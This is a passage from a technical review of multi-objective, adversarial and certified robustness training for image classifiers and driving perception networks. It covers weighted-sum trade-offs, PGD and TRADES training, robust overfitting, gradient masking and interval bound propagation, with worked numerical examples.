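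Xin and colleagues trained 54 networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine weightings and six learning rates, to trace the front of best trade-offs that weighted sums can reach. MGDA, PCGrad and other methods all reached that front, but none exceeded it. In most runs, their task weights barely changed during training. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut the speed from about twelve steps a second to five. A weighted sum on a network with four times as many layers ran slightly faster than that and gave better results at every trade-off. On Cityscapes, weighted sums clearly outperformed the gradient methods on the test images.

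Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have found the opposite. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 attributes to predict, published error rates for MGDA range from 8.3% to 10.8%. In the translation tests, searching only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. A lucky setting can therefore look like a real improvement even when runs are repeated with different seeds. Xin and colleagues disagree with Kurin and colleagues on one point, finding that equal weights are often not good enough and that the balance between the losses was crucial on Cityscapes.

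The main theoretical reply is *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), which studies whether weighted sums can reach the whole front when the tasks share a linear network, a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. It shows that the set of achievable losses consists of several surfaces, and it identifies a common way for weighted sums to fail, called gradient disagreement. So the problem with model B can arise in real networks, though very simple ones. This does not contradict the experiments of Xin and colleagues, because a front can have gaps that the gradient methods do not fill either. On CelebA, for instance, the smooth Chebyshev rule with equal weights clearly beat MGDA (90.2% average accuracy) but did only about as well as most other methods, including the plain sum (90.9%).

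In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) accept that fixed weights can be as good as the gradient methods. They find that the weights that work well have certain features, such as producing gradients of similar size for the different tasks. Their method measures these features to choose fixed weights without an exhaustive search.

Most of this evidence concerns pairs of tasks such as depth and labelling, not a clean loss and a worst-case loss on the same images. None of these studies tuned a weighted sum of those two losses as thoroughly as Xin and colleagues tuned theirs for translation. Xue and colleagues tried five weights on CIFAR-10, and Ye and colleagues tried three for TRADES.

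The same doubt applies to Hotegni and Peitz (2024), in *MOREL*. Their method trains a network to produce similar internal features for an image and its attacked version, and to cluster the features of each class. It combines this feature loss with an existing robust loss, either TRADES or MART, a similar loss that concentrates on misclassified examples. The combination uses a formula called conic scalarization:

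$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{2}k_i\,(L_i-a_i)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{2}(L_i-a_i)$$

Collecting terms turns this formula into a weighted sum with weights $k_i+\gamma$, minus a constant. With their settings, the weights are 0.10002 and 0.90002. The formula therefore cannot reach points like B that other weighted sums miss, and any gain must come from the feature loss or the training settings.

On CIFAR-10, with a large network and MART, the best models with and without MOREL differed by only 0.1 points in both clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-100, MOREL raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% and accuracy under the same attack from 31.4% to 32.1%. Hotegni and Peitz tuned their own settings by hand but ran TRADES and MART with the original authors' settings. Xin and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison.

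### One network for many trade-offs

Each of these rules gives one model per setting, so exploring the front means training many networks. An alternative is to train a single network $f_\theta(x,w)$ that takes the weight as a second input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\,w\,L_1(\theta,w)+(1-w)\,L_2(\theta,w)\Big]$$

For each batch, the training program draws a random $w$, feeds it to the network (often by using it to rescale the values at intermediate layers), and uses the same $w$ in the loss. After training, the designer can try different values of $w$ on the same network and choose one.

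This saves a lot of training, but the network uses one set of parameters for every trade-off, so it may do worse at each than a dedicated network would. The weighted sum also still misses some trade-offs. In the three-model example, an ideal network of this kind would behave like C for $w$ below 2/3 and like A above it, but never like B. Training with a Chebyshev loss instead would avoid this gap.

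In a car, $w$ also becomes part of the safety case. If the designer fixes $w$ before release, a verifier can treat the result as an ordinary network. If the car may change $w$ while driving, for instance to be more cautious near a school, the proof has to cover every value $w$ can take, and the software that sets $w$ becomes safety-critical too.

### Starting accurate or starting cautious

The designer also has to decide where training begins. Zhao and Kronqvist start from an accurate network, which is convenient because such networks are readily available and clean accuracy is easy to monitor as caution improves.

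Lam and Meesena give a reason to start from a cautious model instead when the caution loss is the probability of a rare catastrophe. They call a starting point safe if the catastrophe is roughly no more likely there than at the best solution. They prove that with a safe start and efficient gradient estimates, the number of samples needed grows more slowly than exponentially as the catastrophe becomes rarer. Without a safe start, on some problems the number grows exponentially with any constant or decreasing step size.

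A problem from their proof shows why. Two non-negative numbers $u$ and $v$ stand in for the network's parameters:

$$\min_{u,v}\;\;u^2+v+e^{20}\,e^{-u-v}$$

The last term is the weighted risk, and the best solution is $u=0.5$, $v=19.5$. At the risky starting point (5, 0), the slope of the risk term is about 3.3 million in each direction, so a step size of 0.001 moves both $u$ and $v$ to around 3,000. The slope in $v$ there is only about 1, so returning takes about three million steps. A step size of about 0.000006 prevents the jump, but then moving $v$ by one unit takes more than 160,000 steps wherever the slope is 1. From the cautious point (0, 30), the slopes are never much larger than 1, and a step size of 0.1 gets close to the solution in under 200 steps.

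The efficient gradient estimates matter because a random batch will rarely contain a catastrophe. In another of their examples, estimating an extreme value of a bell curve, ordinary sampling from a safe start needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable as a method that deliberately samples rare cases.

The proofs assume that the combined objective is convex, but a neural network's objective is not. The argument is also weaker for perturbations inside an $\varepsilon$-ball, because an attack finds harmful images near most inputs of an ordinary network, so failures there are not rare. It fits better when the caution loss is something like the chance of missing a pedestrian in a simulator where such misses are rare.

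A cautious start is easy to find, since a detector that places every box just in front of the bumper would qualify. In Lam and Meesena's analysis, the total objective very probably never exceeds twice its starting value during a well-configured run, which also limits the risk throughout training. If training from a cautious start ends early, the model brakes too often, whereas a model trained from an accurate start may still fail when the image changes slightly.

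## Training against the worst perturbation an attack can find

Whichever rule combines the two losses, training needs an estimate of the worst-case loss for every batch of images. Adversarial training gets the estimate from an attack. An inner search looks for a harmful perturbation of each training image while the weights stay fixed. An outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, give the standard form:

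$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)$$

There is no separate clean loss here, because each perturbation set already contains the unaltered image.

### A linear classifier, where the worst case is exact

Suppose a classifier computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The margin $m=y\,(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right. If an attack may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, it does the most harm by moving every input the full distance in whichever direction lowers the margin. Input $k$ then costs $\varepsilon|w_k|$, so the worst margin is

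$$m-\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$$

Suppose a linear model has weights (2, −1) and a margin of 0.5. The absolute weights sum to 3, so the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ reduces the margin by $3\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the margin is 0.2 and the answer stays right. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the margin is −0.1 and the answer is wrong. The margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon=0.5/3$, or about 0.17.

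One training step shows what the outer update does. Let the input be (0.5, 0.5) with label +1 and $b=0$, which gives a margin of 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the worst input is (0.3, 0.7). A gradient step of size 1 at that input, using the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, changes the weights to about (2.16, −0.63) and raises the worst margin from −0.1 to 0.20. The same step at the unaltered input would raise it only to 0.09. The step at the attacked input does better partly because it moves the second weight closer to zero, which reduces the sum of absolute weights to 2.79.

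### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the most harmful direction changes from point to point inside the perturbation set, and no formula gives the worst image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a bad one in small steps:

1. Start from a random image in the perturbation set.
2. With the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
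4. Return any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often ten times during training and more often in tests.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x'_t),y\big)\Big)$$

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) uses the common settings $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=2/255$. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 256-step scale and the random start puts it at 103. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, the search moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The outer update then uses the final image as an ordinary training example with its original label.

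For the linear classifier, a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original input lands exactly on the worst-case input. Researchers first trained deep networks with a single step too. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) traces the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used one gradient step, and to Madry and colleagues, who proposed the multi-step version, PGD training, in 2017. PGD training has been the standard baseline since. Its drawback is computing time, because ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes to every weight update.

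### TRADES and its weight β

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which brings the clean loss back as a separate term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the perturbed image differ from those for the clean one. If a detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, with the rest on "no pedestrian", the divergence is 0.09. The clean loss is $-\log 0.8=0.22$. The total loss is 0.50 with $\beta=3$ and 0.77 with $\beta=6$, and most of the 0.77 comes from the divergence term.

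The second term doesn't use the label, so a model that gives every input the same output would minimize it. The inner search also needs its random start here, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x'=x$.

Raising $\beta$ should lower clean accuracy and increase robustness, and at low values both effects are large. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports results for ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. When $\beta$ rose from 0.2 to 2.0, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 81.9%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at $\varepsilon=8/255$ rose from 3.3% to 41.5%.

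Beyond a certain point, raising $\beta$ can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied $\beta$ from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.3% with $\beta=3$ and then fell to 70.7%, so settings of 4, 5 and 6 were worse than 3 on both measures. Earlier work had found 5 to be best for the older WideResNet design, so a value of $\beta$ chosen for one architecture is only a starting point for another.

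### What improves the scores

Much recent work changes the training loss. Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, adds a term that makes the network's raw class scores $z$ change evenly on the way from the clean image to the attacked one. Write $\tilde x$ for the image halfway between them. Up to a constant factor, the term is

$$\Big\|\,z(\tilde x)-\tfrac12\big(z(x)+z(x')\big)\Big\|^2$$

They added it after noticing that, when a PGD-trained network is attacked, its scores move less on the images that still fool it than on the images it handles correctly. Making the scores move even less seemed unlikely to help with the images that fool it.

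*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts with training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Weakening the perturbation on these images during training barely changed robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The paper's method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker perturbations on the easily misclassified images. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. It then trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to the average of its predictions for the two copies before the attack.

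The table compares both methods with plain PGD training and two of the strongest models available. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

| Training | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| PGD with RPAT | ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
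| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 51.8% |
| RPAT, strongest version | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.6% | 55.8% |
| TRADES with generated images | ViT-L/2 (vision transformer) | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The new losses gain about one point over plain PGD training, but the gain depends on the base loss. Adding RPAT to TRADES barely changed robust accuracy, and adding it to the related MART loss lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On ResNet-18, RAAT beat the best of its four baselines by 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy, margins about as large as the spread between its three training runs.

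Routine training choices can matter more. Pan and Yao ran more than twenty training methods three times each, with the same network, schedule and data. Most save time by using a single attack step plus some safeguard. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao do not give $\varepsilon$, but the scores are in the range that other studies report at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
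|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |
| LIET (single step) | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS (single step) | 80.5% | 53.1% | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
| SSAT (single step) | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 2,121 s |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final network. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by six points and added almost no time, but clean accuracy fell by three points. A new loss could easily look better than it is if the baseline doesn't use weight averaging. LIET came within half a point of the best robust accuracy in little more than a third of the time.

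More training data and larger networks account for the jump to 75%. Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized vision transformer with different proportions of images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With only CIFAR-10's own images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. No reweighting of the two losses has come close to improving both measures by about 17 points, as this did. Their best network was larger and trained for 10,000 epochs. Pan and Yao caution that very large sets of generated images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores.

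MeanSparse led the public leaderboard RobustBench in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Its lead of 0.3 points over the transformer is well within the uncertainty of a 10,000-image test, and the transformer is more accurate on clean images. The leading models on harder datasets have lower robust accuracy, with 44.8% on CIFAR-100 at the same radius and 62.1% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the smaller radius of 4/255. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so models not listed there may have scored higher. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in clean and robust accuracy from using a diffusion model's internal features, as well as its images, to guide training.

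### Detectors and segmentation networks

A detector on a car outputs many boxes per image, rather than the single answer a classifier gives. An attack on the detector still perturbs the pixels of the whole image, but the loss it raises is usually the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss. The attack can remove a box, add a false one or move one.

The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by confidence and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps a true box enough. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found), and mAP averages it over the classes. The evaluator computes mAP once on unmodified images and once on attacked ones. Networks that outline individual objects get the same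 two scores, with masks in place of boxes. For networks that label every pixel, the usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eleven ordinary networks on 1,000 driving images with 40 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon=16/255$. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 30.2 mAP to 0.18. Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects, fell from 19.8 to 0.01. The least affected network of either kind, the transformer-based Mask2Former, still fell from 21.0 to 2.8. Perturbations computed against Faster R-CNN also degraded other networks. They cut Mask R-CNN to 1.5 mAP when both used the same feature extractor, while a detector containing a transformer fell less, from 31.8 to 17.0.

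These networks had no adversarial training, so the figures show that a defence is needed but not how much clean mAP it would lose. There is much less evidence on this loss for detectors than on the accuracy loss for classifiers. The classifier figures do not apply to detectors, because mAP also depends on box positions and false alarms. To measure the loss, a team has to train its own detector twice from the same starting weights, once with adversarial training and once without, and compare clean mAP. It should also count missed pedestrians and false detections at the confidence threshold the car will use, since mAP averages over all thresholds.

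If the inner search maximises a segmentation loss averaged over pixels, it will raise the loss almost entirely on road and sky, because a pedestrian 80 metres from SMIRK's camera covers only about 0.03% of the picture. Training on the resulting images will do little to make the model more robust on the pedestrian. The designer can give pedestrian pixels more weight in the inner loss. For a detector, raising the classification loss and raising the localisation loss can require opposite changes to the same pixel, so an attack on their sum may find the worst case for neither. Each step also takes far more computation than on CIFAR-10, because a SMIRK image has about 350 times as many pixels.

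### When more training makes the network weaker

Adversarial training can lose much of its gain if it runs a few epochs too long, whereas the same excess usually does little damage in ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how, in this robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. The loss on the attacked training images keeps falling, so monitoring it does not reveal the problem.

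Engineers can detect robust overfitting by attacking held-out images after every epoch and comparing the best saved network with the last one. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the network with the highest PGD accuracy on them. Wu and colleagues skipped this check to keep their process simple and used the last network.

Single-step training can fail more abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness collapses to almost nothing while clean accuracy stays high. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the single-step method ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures would fit two sound runs at about 47% and one failed run at about 3%. By the same arithmetic, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD, so anyone who trained once and tested only with PGD could have released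 the failed model.

### Attacks that miss the weakness

SSAT also scored 13 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD, and Xue and colleagues' conflict-aware method scored 39 points lower. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the loss becomes so flat or jagged around the images that following its gradient no longer leads to the harmful perturbations, although they still exist. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, notes that even TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings.

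Training can produce masking unintentionally. The outer update lowers PGD's estimate of the worst-case loss, either by making the network more robust or by making high-loss perturbations harder for PGD to find. In the linear classifier, only greater robustness can lower the estimate, because the attack is exact.

A few checks expose the problem. Accuracy should hardly change when the attack gets more steps or more random starts. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does. If $\varepsilon$ grows until the object has vanished, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. Even with sound networks, the choice of attack can change the ranking. For example, LIET beat weight-averaged PGD training under 50-step PGD but lost to it under AutoAttack.

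### Perturbations outside the training set-up

A network tends to withstand perturbations of about the size it trained on. Hou and Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several perturbation radii, then attacked each network at all of those radii with 20-step PGD. The last row shows their own network, which takes $\varepsilon$ as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features.

| Trained at | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
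|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Range of radii, $\varepsilon$ as input | 93.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu gave the network in the last row the true attack strength in each column, which a car would not know, and it had the best result in every column except clean accuracy. When the strength they gave it was fixed at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 87.4%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 it scored 25.3%, while the network trained at that radius scored 31.3%. This contradicts their claim that it matches or surpasses the best fixed-radius network under every attack they tried. Both scores are low for the architecture, which reached 46.7% with plain PGD training in Wang and Liu's experiments.

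Models have even more trouble withstanding other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When an image counted as correct only if the model withstood all of them, accuracy was worse than random guessing. Training a car's perception model inside the $\varepsilon$-ball therefore gives no reason to expect protection from a printed patch, a rotation or a change of light. Each of these needs its own inner search and its own test, and training on several at once forces compromises between them.

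### Paying for the inner search

In Pan and Yao's comparison, PGD training took three to four times as long as the fastest single-step methods. It took about eight hours on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are only 64 pixels wide.

Memory also limits adversarial training. Wang, Ding and Wang found that 5% of a vision transformer's weights received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero in the trained network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, whereas zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. They therefore updated only the important weights of a pretrained network. This beat full adversarial training under all four attacks they used on one of three architectures, and came close on the other two. The graphics card then has less to store, but it still has to compute the full gradient at every step and run every attack step.

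### Evidence without proof

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Even if each can only go up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, there are more than $10^{924}$ possible perturbed images, and a 50-step PGD attack tests only about 50 of them. The attack uses the gradient to find images with higher loss, so its failure to find a harmful one is evidence that none exists. But following the gradient leads only to a nearby peak of the loss, and there may be a higher one elsewhere among the allowed perturbations.

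A robust accuracy of 75% therefore means that at least 25% of the test images have a known failure inside the perturbation set or were wrong to begin with. The other 75% have survived the attacks tried so far, and a stronger attack can only lower the figure. A safety case should report the figure as a test result, along with the attack, its steps and restarts, the radius and the set of images. The figure cannot support a claim that no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ will make the detector miss a pedestrian. That claim requires an upper bound on the loss over the entire perturbation set.

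## Training with provable bounds on the worst case

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound because it can miss the worst image. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that made a small network misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two. If the upper bound on the usual cross-entropy loss for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack can succeed.

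### Interval bound propagation by hand

The cheapest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a guaranteed range for every neuron, layer by layer, from the ranges of the inputs. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, each of which may change by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z=h_2-h_1$$

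The function relu keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $z$ be the model's score for "pedestrian" minus its score for "no pedestrian", and suppose the designer requires $z$ to be above 0.1.

1. The inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.3].
2. The smallest possible $x_1-x_2$ is 0.5 − 0.3 and the largest is 0.7 − 0.1, so $h_1$ lies in [0.2, 0.6].
3. In the same way, $h_2$ lies in [0.6, 1.0].
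4. The smallest possible $h_2-h_1$ is 0.6 − 0.6 and the largest is 1.0 − 0.2, so IBP gives [0.0, 0.8] for $z$.

The true range is narrower, at [0.2, 0.6], because both hidden neurons stay positive throughout the set and so $z=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$. The network meets the requirement, but IBP cannot prove it. The error comes from step 4, which combines the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$. The lowest $h_2$ needs $x_1=0.5$ and the highest $h_1$ needs $x_1=0.7$, so no single input produces both. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives the simplest case of this dependency problem: for $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ in [−1, 1], although it is always 0.

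For a whole layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, IBP stores the centre $\mu$ and the radius $r$ of each range:

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

It then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. The absolute values in $|W|$ prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling, which makes the bounds safe but often too wide. Computing them takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

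### From intervals to a training loss

To turn the ranges into a loss, Gowal and colleagues give the right class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They compute the ordinary loss on these pessimistic scores, $L_{\text{IBP}}$, and add it to the clean loss:

$$\kappa\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ controls the trade-off, with larger values favouring clean accuracy. In the example, with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, the clean lead of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51 and the interval bound of 0.0 gives a loss of 0.69. With $\kappa=1/2$, the total is 0.60.

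Merging the last layer with the subtraction of scores tightens the bound. Suppose the network computed the two class scores separately, as $h_1+h_2$ and $2h_1$. Their ranges are [0.8, 1.6] and [0.4, 1.2], and subtracting these ranges gives a lead between −0.4 and 1.2. Simplifying the difference to $h_2-h_1$ before applying intervals gives [0.0, 0.8] again.

Training on this loss from the start usually goes badly because the ranges in an untrained network are enormous. If each neuron adds up 100 inputs with random weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the signal stays about the same size from layer to layer because the signs mostly cancel. But the radius grows tenfold at each layer before relu roughly halves it, so after five layers it is about 3,000 times larger. The loss then depends almost entirely on the width of the ranges, and the quickest way to lower it is to shrink the weights until the network's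 output no longer depends on its input.

Engineers therefore start with a warm-up of ordinary training, at $\varepsilon=0$, and then raise $\varepsilon$ slowly. Gowal and colleagues also lower $\kappa$ gradually from 1 to 1/2. In a recent schedule for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\varepsilon$ stays at zero for one epoch, rises over about the next 120, and stays at its final value for the rest of the 240. An initialisation that keeps the ranges from exploding at the start shortens the process.

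In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 without the gradual increase, and every method they tried became less accurate and less robust. For plain IBP, giving the clean loss a weight of 0.8 reversed part of the decline, which suggests that the clean term can partly replace the schedule.

### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Tighter bounds than IBP's are available at a higher price. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the earlier ones and substitutes these formulas back to the input. In the example, both hidden neurons are always active, so the formulas are exact, $x_1$ cancels, and CROWN gives the true range [0.2, 0.6]. Using CROWN throughout a large network is expensive. CROWN-IBP, which *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, computes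 the ranges of the hidden neurons with IBP and substitutes back only from the output. Its loss uses a mixture of the two lower bounds on the lead:

$$\beta\,\underline z_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}+(1-\beta)\,\underline z_{\text{IBP}}$$

Any mixture of two valid lower bounds is itself valid. With $\beta=0.5$ the example gives 0.1, halfway between 0.2 and 0.0.

In 2019 CROWN-IBP beat the IBP baselines in clean and certified accuracy. With better initialisation, plain IBP has since overtaken it in certified accuracy on most benchmarks. In Durand's collection of published results, IBP reaches 56.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and CROWN-IBP reaches 54.0%, although CROWN-IBP has higher clean accuracy (71.5% against 68.1%). At 8/255 IBP is higher on both measures.

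One explanation, which Durand takes from work by Jovanović and colleagues, is that tight bounds can be harder to optimise because they jump or react sharply when the weights change. When a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, CROWN replaces relu with straight lines. Its usual rule sets the lower line to $y=0$ for an input range of [−1, 0.99], but to $y=x$, whose lowest value is −1, for [−1, 1.01]. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower bound by a whole unit, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The same change moves the interval bound only from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01].

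IBP training can also tighten the bound. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reviews work that measures tightness as the radius of the smallest correct box divided by the radius that IBP computes. In the example, this ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The ratio falls with depth and width in an untrained network, and rises during IBP training if the network is wide enough. By the end of training, the IBP bound may be close to exact. For Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.3$, IBP alone bounded the worst-case error at 8.2%, and a far slower exact solver lowered this only to 8.05%.

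This adaptation has a drawback called over-regularisation. A network that computed $z=\mathrm{relu}(2x_2)$ directly would give the same answers as the example network throughout the perturbation set, and IBP would find its exact range. Training on interval bounds therefore favours the simpler network. But the two networks differ outside the perturbation set. At $x_1=0.1$, $x_2=0.6$, the original gives 0.7 and the simpler one gives 1.2. If fitting the data requires the original function, the simplification reduces clean accuracy.

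IBP greatly reduced clean accuracy on large tasks. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, clean accuracy was 51.2% with ordinary training, 48.5% with PGD training and 16.0% with IBP. The IBP network's certified accuracy was 6.1% at a radius of only 1/255.

Part of the damage comes from requiring the same radius for every image. Nurlanov and colleagues instead find the largest radius at which IBP still proves the right answer for each image, and train at that radius to increase it. They compared this with plain IBP by varying $\kappa$ in both. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their networks had an average certified radius of 18% of the permitted maximum, against 9% for plain IBP. This helps if partial protection on difficult images is worth having, but not if a designer has to guarantee one fixed radius.

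### Losses between the attack and the bound

Newer methods reduce over-regularisation by training on a value between the attack's estimate and the interval bound. SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP to a smaller box around the harmful image, with radius $\tau=\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If necessary, it first moves the image slightly inwards so that the box stays inside the original set. In the example, the worst input has $x_2=0.1$, so with $\tau=0.02$ the box is centred at (0.6, 0.12). IBP then puts $z$ in [0.16, 0.32], and the loss uses 0.16 instead of 0.0.

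MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Both terms in this sum estimate the same worst-case loss, one from below and one from above, so it differs from the similar-looking weighted sum of a clean and a caution loss. CC-IBP, a closely related method, mixes the leads before computing the loss. The table shows the settings that control each method and the loss each gives in the example.

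| Method | Setting | Value in the example | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | none | 0.598 |
| SABR | box radius $\tau$, from 0 to $\varepsilon$ | 0.02 | 0.616 |
| CC-IBP | $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| CROWN-IBP | $\beta$, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| MTL-IBP | $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.646 |
| IBP without a clean term | $\kappa=0$ | 0 | 0.693 |

Lowering $\tau$ or $\alpha$ generally raises clean accuracy. Certified accuracy often rises at first too, because the network is less restricted, but then collapses when the bound has too little influence. The best value depends heavily on the task, so Kaulen and colleagues compare these methods by their whole Pareto fronts.

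The mixed losses of SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. SABR's 0.16 does not cover inputs outside the small box, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training, even when the training loss is low. Intervals may no longer be enough for that proof. Durand notes that for TinyImageNet networks trained with such losses, IBP certifies under 1% of the images, whereas branch and bound, a slow verifier that splits the problem into cases, certifies about 26%.

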